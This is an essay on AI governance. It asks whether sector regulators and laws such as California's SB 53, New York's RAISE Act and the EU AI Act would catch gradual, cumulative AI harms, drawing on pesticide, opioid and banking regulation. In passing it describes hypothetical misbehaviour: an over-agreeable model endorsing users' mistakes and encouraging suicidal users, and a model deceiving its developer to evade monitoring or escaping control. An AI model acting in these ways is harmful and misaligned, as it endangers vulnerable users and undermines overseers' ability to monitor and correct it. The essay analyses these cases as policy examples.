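A slow harm gives people time to notice it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that society will understand the problem much better once it begins and could use AI to help solve it. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would have even more time. The essay also doubts that people as a whole would lose power, because they would still own the companies and could tax any income that AI systems earned. It considers a small elite much more likely to end up with most of the power, at least if developers can make AI do what people want. Most people would still lose power in that case, and sector regulators are no better equipped to prevent it.

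Having time to respond helps only if the change is reversible. If a country stopped training radiologists in 2030, it would notice little at first, because those already qualified would keep working. Once it ran short, training replacements from the start of medical school would take more than a decade. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also raises doubt about whether a society whose public understanding has already declined could recognise the problem and agree on what to do.

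Governments can be slow even when they know about a risk and have the power to act. In April 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that Britain's powers over critical financial suppliers were "sitting unused", as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports. The Treasury made its first designations three months later. The danger there was a sudden failure, which is easier to explain to ministers than a slow decline.

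Measurement would make the extra time more useful. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard legislation is for people to understand. A national statistics office could collect much of this without any power over AI companies.

### The premise with the least evidence

The case for gradual disempowerment depends most on the claim that institutions serve people largely because those institutions need people. If that is wrong, widespread job losses would still be a serious economic problem, but voters could instruct their governments to deal with it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence".

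Their main evidence is an analogy with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Such governments are often less answerable to the public. But many of them were undemocratic before they had oil money, so their history is weak evidence of what would happen to an established democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982, yet its politicians still compete for votes, often by promising larger payments. Pensioners are also a problem for the theory. They do little paid work, but governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote.

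None of these cases settles the matter, because Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a country where almost nobody's labour is needed, and no such country has ever existed. Alaskans and Norwegians still do most of the work where they live, and pensioners have children and grandchildren whose labour the state needs.

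## How have other fields regulated harm that builds up across products and firms?

Regulators of pesticides, painkillers and banks first judged each product or bank on its own, and harm built up even though each one passed. Governments later tried to make them assess the combined harm as well. If those regulators learned to do this, sector regulators might learn to do the same for AI, though its effects are spread over many sectors.

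### Five chemicals at 0.4

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a legal limit, called a tolerance, for the residue of each pesticide on each American food. Until 1996 it mostly assessed each chemical alone. But a child may eat traces of several insecticides in one meal. Organophosphates, a large family of insecticides, all block the same enzyme, which nerves need to switch off their signals.

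The simplest way to add such exposures together is the hazard index. A toxicologist divides the amount of each chemical that a person takes in (E) by the amount considered safe (S), then adds up the results:

HI = E₁/S₁ + E₂/S₂ + … + Eₙ/Sₙ

The usual limit for the sum is 1. Suppose a child takes in five chemicals, each at 0.4 of its safe level. Each is well below its own safe level, but the total is 2.0, twice the limit. Safe levels include a wide margin, so the child will not necessarily fall ill, but the margin is half as wide as the regulator intended. The sum is meaningful only if the chemicals do the same kind of damage. A total that combines a liver poison with a nerve poison is hard to interpret.

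Congress included that restriction in the Food Quality Protection Act, which it passed unanimously in 1996. According to EPA's *Summary of the Food Quality Protection Act*, the law required the agency to consider combined exposure to pesticides with "common mechanisms of toxicity" and to add up each pesticide's residues in food, water and homes. EPA also had to apply an extra tenfold safety factor for children unless good data supported a different one, and to reassess every existing tolerance within ten years.

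### What the organophosphate review changed

The EPA identified the organophosphates as its first group in 1999, published a preliminary total in 2001 and finished in August 2006, just within the ten-year deadline. Its method was more elaborate than a hazard index but followed the same idea. The EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) explains that scientists chose one well-studied chemical, methamidophos, and rated the potency of the others against it. A milligram of a pesticide twice as potent counted as two milligrams of methamidophos.

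They then compared people's total intake with the dose that reduced the enzyme's activity in rats' brains by 10 per cent. The agency wanted that dose to be at least 100 times the intake, allowing a factor of ten for differences between rats and humans and another for differences among humans. A margin of 100 is equivalent to a hazard index of 1.

Nearly every group had a margin of at least 100, even at the 99.9th percentile of exposure. Children aged three to five had a margin of 99. The margin for young children in southern Florida was only 61, equivalent to a hazard index of about 1.6, because an insecticide used on sugarcane might reach drinking water for about 16 days a year. The EPA accepted both results. It thought its estimates for Florida's water were much too high, partly because it had assumed that every grower sprayed on the same day, and it required water tests to check.

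Calculating the group total may not have changed much by itself. The EPA credits the result largely to restrictions it had already imposed while reviewing pesticides one by one. The makers of chlorpyrifos and diazinon, two common organophosphates, agreed in 2000 to end most home uses, a year before the agency published its first group total. But the same Act had made those individual reviews stricter, and officials who know they will later have to add up the risks from a group of pesticides have more reason to reduce the risk from each one. Across all pesticides, the agency reassessed 9,721 tolerances and revoked or changed almost 4,000.

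People's exposure to organophosphate insecticides fell. *Have Regulatory Efforts to Reduce Organophosphorus Insecticide Exposures Been Effective?* (Clune, Ryan and Barr, 2012) compared urine samples taken from 197 adults between 1988 and 1994 with samples taken from 2,874 adults in 1999–2004. The median concentration of organophosphate breakdown products fell by more than half. The earlier group did not represent the whole country, and consumers might have avoided these chemicals anyway. However, the type of breakdown product left by chlorpyrifos and diazinon fell more than the other type, which suggests that the withdrawals made a difference.

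Use took longer to fall. It rose from 75 million pounds in 1996 to 91 million in 1999, mainly because of a government campaign against a cotton pest, then dropped to 46 million by 2004. *US and World Pesticide Use*, a summary of EPA figures by the campaign group Pesticide Action Network, puts organophosphate insecticide use at 20 million pounds in 2012.

### What the pesticide total leaves out

The Act's total covers exposure from food, water, homes and other sources outside work. If a farmworker handles organophosphates all day and eats traces of them at dinner, the total includes only the traces in the food, even though both exposures affect the same nerves. The EPA assesses risks to workers separately. It also calculates a separate total for the N-methyl carbamates, another family of insecticides, because they block the same enzyme in a slightly different way.

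According to EPA's *Cumulative Assessment of Risk from Pesticides*, the agency has assessed only five such groups. In a March 2026 presentation, thirty years after the Act, Messina (2026), of the agency's pesticide office, listed a framework for adding exposures across groups as still to be developed.

A total can also measure the wrong harm. EPA's inspector general reported in 2006 that the agency's required tests did not sufficiently examine behaviour, learning or memory in young animals. The total could stay within the limit even if a chemical slowly impaired children's learning at doses too low to affect the enzyme much.

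The second round of reviews has gone worse than the first. The organophosphate reviews began in 2008, according to the EPA's *Groups of Pesticides in Registration Review*. Congress extended the deadline for finishing them to October 2026. According to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Pesticide Action Network North America* (2026), the EPA admitted in April that it would not finish reviewing any of thirteen organophosphates by then. Farmworker and environmental groups had petitioned the agency in 2021 to ban these pesticides. The court declined to order a decision before the deadline but said the groups could return to court afterwards. Meanwhile, the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, was opposing a proposal in Congress to extend the deadline by another five years.

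The EPA intends to recalculate the group's total only after reviewing each chemical separately. In *PANNA Files Writ of Mandamus against EPA for Failing to Respond*, a law firm's commentary, Aidala and Burchi (2025) argue that neither the statute nor the agency's policy clearly determines which uses have to stop if the total is too high. With five chemicals at 0.4 each, a regulator could ban three of them or halve the use of all five, and each manufacturer would prefer a ban on other companies' products.

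### Opioids and the patient in front of the doctor

In 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid, to treat moderate to severe pain. Trials could establish that the drug relieved pain, but not what would happen once doctors had prescribed opioids to millions of people and homes across the country held leftover pills. Many legally dispensed opioids reached people they had not been prescribed for, as the National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017) describes, and the harm spread to families and communities. Overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017.

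In March 2016 the FDA asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, how to consider the wider effects of opioids when approving them. An 18-member committee appointed by the Academies reported in July 2017. It told the FDA to review the safety and effectiveness of all opioids and to consider their effects on families, crime and the demand for heroin, Medical Xpress (2017) reported. People who are addicted may turn to heroin when pills become scarce, so a restriction that makes one product safer can increase the total harm.

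A week earlier, the maker of Opana ER had withdrawn the painkiller at the FDA's request. In 2015, HIV and hepatitis C had spread among people in southern Indiana who shared needles to inject it. Patients who swallowed the tablets as directed faced no such danger, so the agency acted on harm from outside the approved use without a new statute. That counts against calling the gap structural. The evidence would be stronger if the company had refused and a court had upheld the FDA's authority.

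The FDA has since made the wider test part of its thinking, but still applies it to one drug at a time. Scott Gottlieb, then the commissioner, called reducing opioid addiction his "highest immediate priority" in *Statement from FDA Commissioner on Pain Management, Prescription Opioid Abuse*. He and a senior colleague outlined a quantitative framework for assessing opioid risks, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. In 2018 the agency nevertheless approved Dsuvia, a very potent opioid tablet for use in hospitals and similar settings, over the objections of its advisory committee's chairman. Gottlieb then publicly asked how far the FDA should keep judging each opioid on its own merits. The agency's 2019 draft guidance proposed weighing risks to people other than the patient, but set no overall limit that a new opioid would have to fit within.

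The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) did have an overall limit. Every year it sets a quota for how much oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, American companies may make, and manufacturers and distributors report their shipments to it. Between 2002 and 2013 the DEA raised the quota several-fold, because the quota was supposed to meet medical need and doctors were prescribing more. Officials tracked the quantity of the drug rather than addiction to it, so the limit rose as addiction grew. In 2018 Congress told the DEA to consider overdose deaths and the diversion of drugs to the illegal market when setting quotas.

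Total opioid deaths are a poor measure of whether these reforms worked. Opioid prescriptions had been falling since 2012, well before the committee reported, but illegally made fentanyl then drove deaths far higher.

### Ten sound banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly asked whether each bank could survive its own losses. But a response that makes one bank safer can endanger the rest. Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and capital of 8, and must keep its capital at 8 per cent of its assets. It loses 2, leaving capital of 6 and assets of 98. Its supervisor would approve if it then sold assets worth 23 and used the money to repay debt, because that would bring its capital back to 8 per cent of its assets.

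If ten banks hold similar assets and all sell some of them at once, they find few buyers and prices drop. If prices fall by 3 per cent, each bank loses another 2.25 on the 75 of assets it has left. Its capital ratio is then about 5.2 per cent, lower than the 6.1 per cent it had before selling.

Macroprudential supervisors try to manage risks that build up across the financial system as a whole. They can make banks build up extra capital during a boom and let them use it in a slump, demand more capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage, or limit how much people may borrow relative to their income. They can also test all the large banks against the same imagined recession, which reveals losses that the banks would suffer together.

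In finance, governments created new bodies to address risks that build up across firms. The United States set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, and some people have since proposed a similar council for AI. The EU's European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations, and the recipients must comply or explain why not. Britain gave its Financial Policy Committee stronger powers. The committee sets the extra capital that banks must hold in good times and can give the other financial regulators binding directions on certain matters.

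The results are moderately encouraging. Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven compared 119 countries between 2000 and 2013 and found that credit grew more slowly where governments used such tools. The link was weaker in richer and more financially open countries, and there were signs that borrowers turned to foreign lenders instead. Countries also tend to adopt the tools when credit is already booming, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In March 2020 the British committee let banks use the extra capital it had required them to hold, and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. It is hard to tell how much banks lent as a result, because the government was also guaranteeing loans.

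A regulator can monitor a whole system without being able to control it. In September 2022 the price of British government bonds fell sharply. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to protect themselves against changes in interest rates, which was a sensible precaution for each fund. When bond prices fell, these funds all needed cash and sold bonds to get it, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. One of its committees had examined this risk in 2018 but had not expected prices to fall so fast. The pension funds also answered to a different regulator, and many of the investment funds they used were based in Ireland or Luxembourg.

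### The fight over non-banks

The American council can place companies that are not banks under Federal Reserve supervision if their distress or activities could threaten financial stability. This requires a vote of two-thirds of its members, including the chair. Congress gave it this power because of the insurer AIG, which had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities and in 2008 needed a rescue that eventually reached $182 billion.

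The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered the costs. The council released the other three by 2018 and has designated no company of this kind since.

The standard for designation has changed with the government. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the council decided in 2019 to deal with risky activities first, through existing regulators, and to designate a company only as a last resort. It dropped that order of priority in 2023 and proposed restoring it in March 2026. The U.S. Treasury says the vote on the proposal was unanimous.

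The proposal would make it harder to designate nonbank companies (American Banker, *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*). A threat would have to be able to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy", a higher threshold than in 2023. The council would also have to estimate how likely the company was to get into trouble and find that the benefits of designation justified the costs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026) notes that this is consistent with the MetLife ruling. Before designation, the company or its regulators would get time to fix the problem, an "off-ramp" described by the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

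The case for caution is reasonable, since designation is expensive for a company and, if several firms do the same risky thing, a rule for the activity treats them all alike. But the demand for evidence of severe damage is hard to meet while a risk is still building up. The council would also count obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as potential risks to stability, so a body created to restrain the financial system could argue for looser rules.

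Under the proposal, the council could write to a particular regulator about a risk and request a written reply, by a set date, saying what it planned to do. This would make shared problems harder to ignore. In a regulatory commons, each agency waits for the others to act, but after such a letter one of them would at least have to answer, even if only to say that it planned to do nothing.

### What AI has and lacks

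Regulators in these fields could assess the total harm only when they had a common unit for measuring it, a legal duty to add it up, and data from beyond any single firm. They also needed the power to reduce the total.

| | Pesticides | Opioids | Banking | Gradual AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Loss of enzyme activity, within one chemical family | Deaths and addiction, though quotas use kilograms | Money | Available for a few harms |
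| Duty to add up | Since 1996 | For production quotas, not for drug approval | Since about 2010 | Not for sector regulators, except partly in finance |
| Data across firms | Government tests of food | Shipment reports and death records | Banks' returns and shared stress tests | Surveys of adoption, while developers hold most records of use |
| Power to cut the total | Ending or restricting uses | Approvals and quotas | Capital rules and lending limits | Divided among sectors |

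The common unit is the hardest part to supply. Nobody knows how to weigh a radiologist's lost skill against a voter's worse information, and a single index of AI harm would be as hard to interpret as a total that combined liver poisons with nerve poisons. The pesticide law suggests the more modest approach of adding up only harms that share a mechanism, such as those of organophosphates, which act on the same enzyme. The harms of an over-agreeable model are a good candidate, because the same fault causes them across different uses. A tester could measure how often the model endorses users' mistakes in tutoring, health advice and customer service, then weight each figure by the number of people affected.

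Some AI totals are easier to calculate, such as AI's share of national income or the share of essential services that depend on one developer. But there is no agreed level at which these totals become dangerous, so officials might treat each increase as a sign of healthy demand, as the DEA did with oxycodone.

A legal duty is easier to create because a legislature can impose one. The deadline in the 1996 Act probably mattered as much as the duty, since the EPA met it and has been slower since Congress began granting extensions. But the EPA already regulated every pesticide, and the financial bodies deal with a single industry. Even so, when they added up risks, they missed or mishandled those across a regulatory boundary, such as farmworkers' exposure and pension funds' borrowing. Adding up the risks of AI would mean crossing many more boundaries, and no sector regulator has authority over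 all the parts.

Regulators can get useful data without access to every company's records. Atwood and Paisley-Jones (2017) write in *Pesticides Industry Sales and Usage* that no federal agency has a programme devoted to measuring the whole pesticide market, so the EPA estimates it by combining surveys, some of them bought from private firms. The best evidence that exposure had fallen came from urine samples. Clune and colleagues could measure the decline only because a health survey had collected samples before the law changed. The equivalent for AI would be to test people directly every few years, for example by having radiologists read scans or students write essays without a model's help. Regulators would need no new power over developers to do this, but they would need to start early to have a baseline.

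## Would laws aimed at AI models catch gradual harm?

No sector regulator has authority over every part of a harm that builds up across sectors. An alternative is to directly regulate the developers whose models all the sectors use, which avoids the boundaries between sectors. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that do this, and members of Congress have proposed another. Whether such laws would catch gradual harm depends on how each one defines harm, and the American ones cover little except disasters.

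### More than 50 people in a single incident

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires all of the following:

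1. The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
2. The harm would arise from a single incident.
3. In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

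Suppose an over-agreeable model encouraged suicidal users, and 60 of them died over a year after separate conversations. The total would exceed 50, but no single conversation would come near that number. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that none of these laws defines the word "incident" by itself, so a lawyer might argue that the faulty update behind all the deaths was one incident. But the lawyer would also have to show that the model had helped with a weapon, escaped control or committed something like a listed crime, and agreeing with a distressed person is not obviously any of these. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore not bring most slow harms within the law.

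Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

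From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. The Act does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the review may change who has to comply but probably won't change which harms the Act covers.

### New York and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition instead. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and does not count a fall in share value as property loss.

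New York's law is easier to adapt than California's. It creates an office inside the state's financial regulator, and that office may consider further reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The office could perhaps ask developers how many hospitals or public bodies depend on each model. But any new requirement has to be consistent with the law's underlying purpose, and a developer might object that the law is about catastrophes.

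Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's figures and the requirement of a single incident, and adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangerous acts. Developers would also have to report stolen model weights and any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. Officials would get earlier warning of a disaster but no more information about slow harms.

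The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This comparison is lopsided because it leaves out harms that aren't catastrophic. If thousands of public bodies adopted a model, the assessment would include the time they saved but not their growing dependence on the model.

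The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. It would also override state laws that impose new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers, though states could still protect consumers and children. Jay Obernolte's office says a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Such a standard might also stop New York's office from asking for the figures on dependence.

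### Europe's wider definition

According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a risk counts as systemic under the EU AI Act only if it is specific to what the Act calls the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread widely through the products built on those models, and it may have significant effects on the EU market, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A government gradually losing the ability to do its own work would arguably be such an effect. The definition does not require deaths, financial losses or an incident.

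The words "specific to" narrow the definition. If a benefits office could become just as dependent on an older, mediocre model, that risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to consider saying explicitly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities.

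That chapter belongs to the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its list of possible systemic risks is long and includes harm to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power. But it singles out four for every signatory to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
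- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

A developer must assess any other risk in the same depth only if its own review identifies that risk as a systemic risk from its model. It must then gather information, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after release (EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025)). A developer has little commercial reason to identify customers' dependence as a systemic risk, because customers who cannot leave are valuable to it.

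Harmful manipulation is the most likely of the four to be gradual, since a model could shift the beliefs of millions of people a little at a time. The category may not cover a model that merely agrees too readily, when nobody is trying to influence anyone. The Code also requires signatories to consider current adoption rates, projected forward, when they identify systemic risks. This requirement gives the AI Office, which supervises these developers for the Commission, some grounds to ask why a company had not considered dependence. None of the American laws has a similar provision.

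### Sixty reports and no pattern

Gomez and colleagues reviewed SB 53, the AI Act, the Code and the reporting systems of fields such as aviation, nuclear safety and public health to work out when an AI incident should trigger an international response. They derived eight criteria from these sources and tested them on ten documented AI incidents and on invented variations of those incidents. Three of the gaps they found matter for gradual harms.

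Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. No rule sets a period over which to count them or a number that would trigger a duty, and nobody is responsible for comparing incidents across developers. In the example of the 60 suicides, European law would do better than California's because its definition of a serious incident includes one that indirectly leads to a death. The developer would have to report each death it learned about, but no rule would require anyone to treat 60 reports differently from one.

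Developers also have no general duty to report near misses. The Code's incident-reporting rules cover near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. The AI Office may then receive the details in four-weekly updates, or in a final report up to 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. It might hear sooner if the developer updates its safety framework or its report on the model, but the developer judges whether a near miss is important enough to require an update.

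In the AI Act, irreversibility matters only for the disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither law requires developers to escalate a minor incident because it could lead to irreversible damage. This gap may matter more for slow harms than for sudden accidents, because slow harms are often hard to reverse, as when a profession stops training new members.

Gomez and colleagues propose counting small incidents together if they have a common cause and happen within a set period. The cause might be a shared model, similar behaviour by several models, or the same pattern of use. Similarly, under the rules that accompany DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology, minor failures already count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, appear to have the same root cause and together meet the criteria for a major one. The proposal would help with the suicides, which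 can be counted as separate events, but not with a harm that involves no incidents.

### One slow harm, step by step

Suppose most of a country's public bodies start using one developer's model to handle benefit claims, planning applications and tax queries. It works well, so they stop replacing caseworkers who leave. If a tenth of the remaining experienced staff go each year, 48 per cent are left after seven years. An agency that needs half its former staff to do the work by hand could then no longer manage without the model. The table below shows what the developer would have to do at each stage.

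| Stage | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER bill | The EU AI Act and its Code |
|---|---|---|
| The developer assesses the model before release | No duty to consider dependence | A duty only if the developer identifies dependence as a systemic risk |
| Agencies adopt it and stop replacing staff | None | Monitoring, if the developer identified the risk |
| Agencies can no longer work without it | None | Further assessment, if monitoring reveals the problem |
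| The developer triples its price | None | None |
| The model fails for a month | None for the outage alone | A report, if the outage leads to a death or another listed harm |

The American laws would impose no duty concerning dependence at any stage. European law could impose one before release, but only if the developer chose to identify the risk.

Even the month-long failure might not count as a serious incident in Europe. To qualify, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, and an outage ends when the model comes back. The country cannot easily reverse the loss of its caseworkers, but that happened over seven years without any incident. The developer would have to report a death or serious harm to someone's health caused by a missed payment, but it might never find out about it.

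The agencies would know how dependent they had become, but these laws do not require them to tell anyone. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that when a general-purpose model with systemic risk causes a serious incident, its provider must report it but the organisations that use the model need not. Both have duties if the AI system also counts as high-risk, but only when there is an incident to report.

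The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses come closer to addressing gradual harm. A public body that uses AI to decide who receives benefits must assign people with the necessary competence and training to oversee the system for as long as the body uses it. An agency that had lost all its experienced caseworkers would struggle to comply. But an agency might satisfy the rule with a few competent supervisors, who could not process a whole country's claims by hand.

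### What a test before release cannot measure

Imagine that two countries adopt the same version of the model. One has a third of its caseworkers keep deciding real claims without AI, and the other lets all its caseworkers go. When the model fails ten years later, only the first country has caseworkers who can take over. No test of the model could have predicted this difference, because the result would have been the same for both countries.

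A good test result could make the problem worse. The more reliable a model is, the more agencies will adopt it and the fewer chances their staff will get to practise doing the work themselves. The developer could truthfully tell the AI Office that each version fails less often than the last, while the damage from any failure keeps growing.

Frequent model releases add another difficulty. If the developer releases a new version every six months, 14 versions appear over the seven years. Each assessment covers the risks from one version, and no single version changes the agencies' position much. A regulator might review all 14 carefully and still find none to object to.

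Tests before release work better for a fault in the model itself, such as agreeing too readily with users. The harm from this fault depends on how widely the model is adopted, but the developer can find and fix it without knowing that. A law that required testing for the fault would catch one important gradual risk, though a developer could pass the test and still leave its customers unable to work without AI.

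### Information that sector regulators lack

Model-level laws could still help indirectly, by giving sector regulators information they cannot get themselves. A bank supervisor, for example, usually knows no more about a model than the bank does. Under the Code, a developer commits to provide the documentation that firms building on its model need, and to answer most further requests within 14 days. National authorities can also obtain information through the AI Office if they need it to supervise a high-risk system.

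Signatories must keep the documentation of earlier versions for ten years after releasing a model. This could help regulators investigate slow harms. If a medical regulator suspected in 2034 that doctors' skills had been declining since 2027, it could at least find out which models the doctors had been using and what the developers had said about those models' limits.

The American arrangements would be less useful to sector regulators. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Its annual summary will combine the reports and remove the names, making it hard to link several incidents to one model. New York's office can pass reports to other government bodies, and the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive them. But these reports concern critical safety incidents and catastrophic risk, so an education or benefits official would rarely find anything relevant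 in them.

Developers' information also has limits. Gomez and colleagues describe the Pravda and Doppelgänger influence campaign, a cluster of incidents linked to Russian military intelligence. Intelligence services, journalists and media monitors detected the campaign, which produced no signal in any developer's systems. A developer can count the claims that a benefits agency sends to its model, but it cannot tell whether the agency could still decide those claims without the model. To find out, someone would have to ask the agency or test its staff.

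Somebody also has to study the information. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter wrote in 2025 that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and that it was nobody's job to follow the most advanced AI development and work out the consequences. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. More money could fix this, but developers would still not be responsible for risks they had left off their lists.

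### Sectors or incidents?

Laws that cover every sector would still miss the decline of the public bodies, or leave it to the developer's judgement, so the division into sectors cannot fully explain why gradual harm is missed. What triggers a legal duty matters at least as much as which industries the law covers. European law already contains several triggers other than a single severe incident.

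| What starts the duty | Example | Slow harm it could help to catch |
|---|---|---|
| One severe incident | SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Almost none |
| Several small incidents with one cause | DORA's rule on repeated failures | A fault that keeps causing minor harm |
| A measured level | The AI Act's figure of 10,000 registered business users, used to help decide which models have a high impact | Growing dependence on one supplier |
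| A date | The annual risk assessment under the Digital Services Act | Change that involves no incidents |

DORA adds up small failures but covers only finance, while SB 53 applies whatever sector uses the model but doesn't add up small failures. A legislature can therefore change what triggers a law without changing which sectors it covers. The annual assessment is probably the most useful for slow harms. Gomez and colleagues consider it too slow to spot clusters of incidents as they happen, but a yearly check is frequent enough for a change that takes a decade. Its main weakness here is that it covers large online platforms, not AI models or the agencies that use them.

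Legislators have good reasons to prefer rules based on incidents. A court can establish that an explosion killed 51 people, but any legal threshold for dangerous dependence would be partly arbitrary, and a vague standard is hard to enforce. Gomez and colleagues make this criticism of the AI Act's own category of infringements of fundamental rights. Wang and colleagues complain that rules for models are broad but shallow. This is also true of the EU definition, which covers society as a whole but leaves most of the detail to developers.

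Some gradual triggers are easy to test, however. A law could require every benefits agency to process its claims without AI for one week every two years. Officials could see whether each agency managed and compare its results with those from two years before. Sector regulators could run such exercises, but many government departments have no sector regulator, so someone else would need to be responsible for the exercises there. Only a body that saw all the results could tell that every agency relied on the same supplier.

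For this harm, then, most of the gap comes from laws that apply only after an incident, and the division into sectors explains a smaller part. The gap is still structural, because the trigger is set by statute and larger budgets would not change it. But replacing the sector regulators with a single AI regulator that used the definitions in SB 53 would leave the gap almost unchanged.

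## Which arrangements could join sector and general oversight?

Sector regulators understand how people in their fields use AI but seldom have power over its developers, while laws aimed at developers mostly apply after a disaster. A government that wants to join the two kinds of oversight needs somebody to do each of these tasks:

- judge uses in context, for instance whether a hospital's nurses will catch a model's mistakes
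- oversee the model that several sectors share
- assign problems that no regulator owns
- track the total effect across sectors

Different harms require different oversight tasks. If a model agrees too readily with everyone, its developer can fix it, so overseeing the shared model addresses most of the problem. If public bodies lose the staff who could work without AI, there may be nothing wrong with the model. Somebody has to notice the trend across many organisations and then make one body responsible for addressing it.

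### The European Union after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission, through its AI Office, solely responsible for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI products and the organisations that use them. For a medical device or a bank's credit scoring, the national authority is usually the existing sector regulator.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, moved this boundary in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises an AI product if the same company or corporate group made both the product and the general-purpose model inside it. The Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers apply from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert. Even where one company made both the model and the product, national and sector authorities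 keep several areas, including goods with their own EU safety laws, critical infrastructure, the courts, and AI that banks or police forces provide.

Suppose the developer of a general-purpose model sells software that uses the model to screen job applicants, and an independent company sells a rival product that uses the same model. The AI Office supervises the developer's product and a national authority supervises the rival product, although a fault in the model would affect both. The national authority also supervises employers that buy either product.

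The Omnibus also reduces the chance that no regulator takes responsibility for a problem. A national authority that suspects a product overseen by the AI Office of breaching the Act can ask the Office to investigate. The Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. But the authority needs good reason to suspect a breach, and a gradual harm may not involve one.

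Manufacturers complained that they had to satisfy both the AI Act and their own product laws. The EU responded by letting the Commission lift duties under the Act where a product law protects people equally well. Machinery now has to comply only with its own safety rules, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU also postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

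One of the EU's simplifications again makes scrutiny depend partly on the maker's stated purpose, a weakness already seen with medical chatbots. AI that serves as a safety component can be high-risk, but the EU now says that a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. A component meant solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify, though it may still face the high-risk duties if its failure could endanger people.

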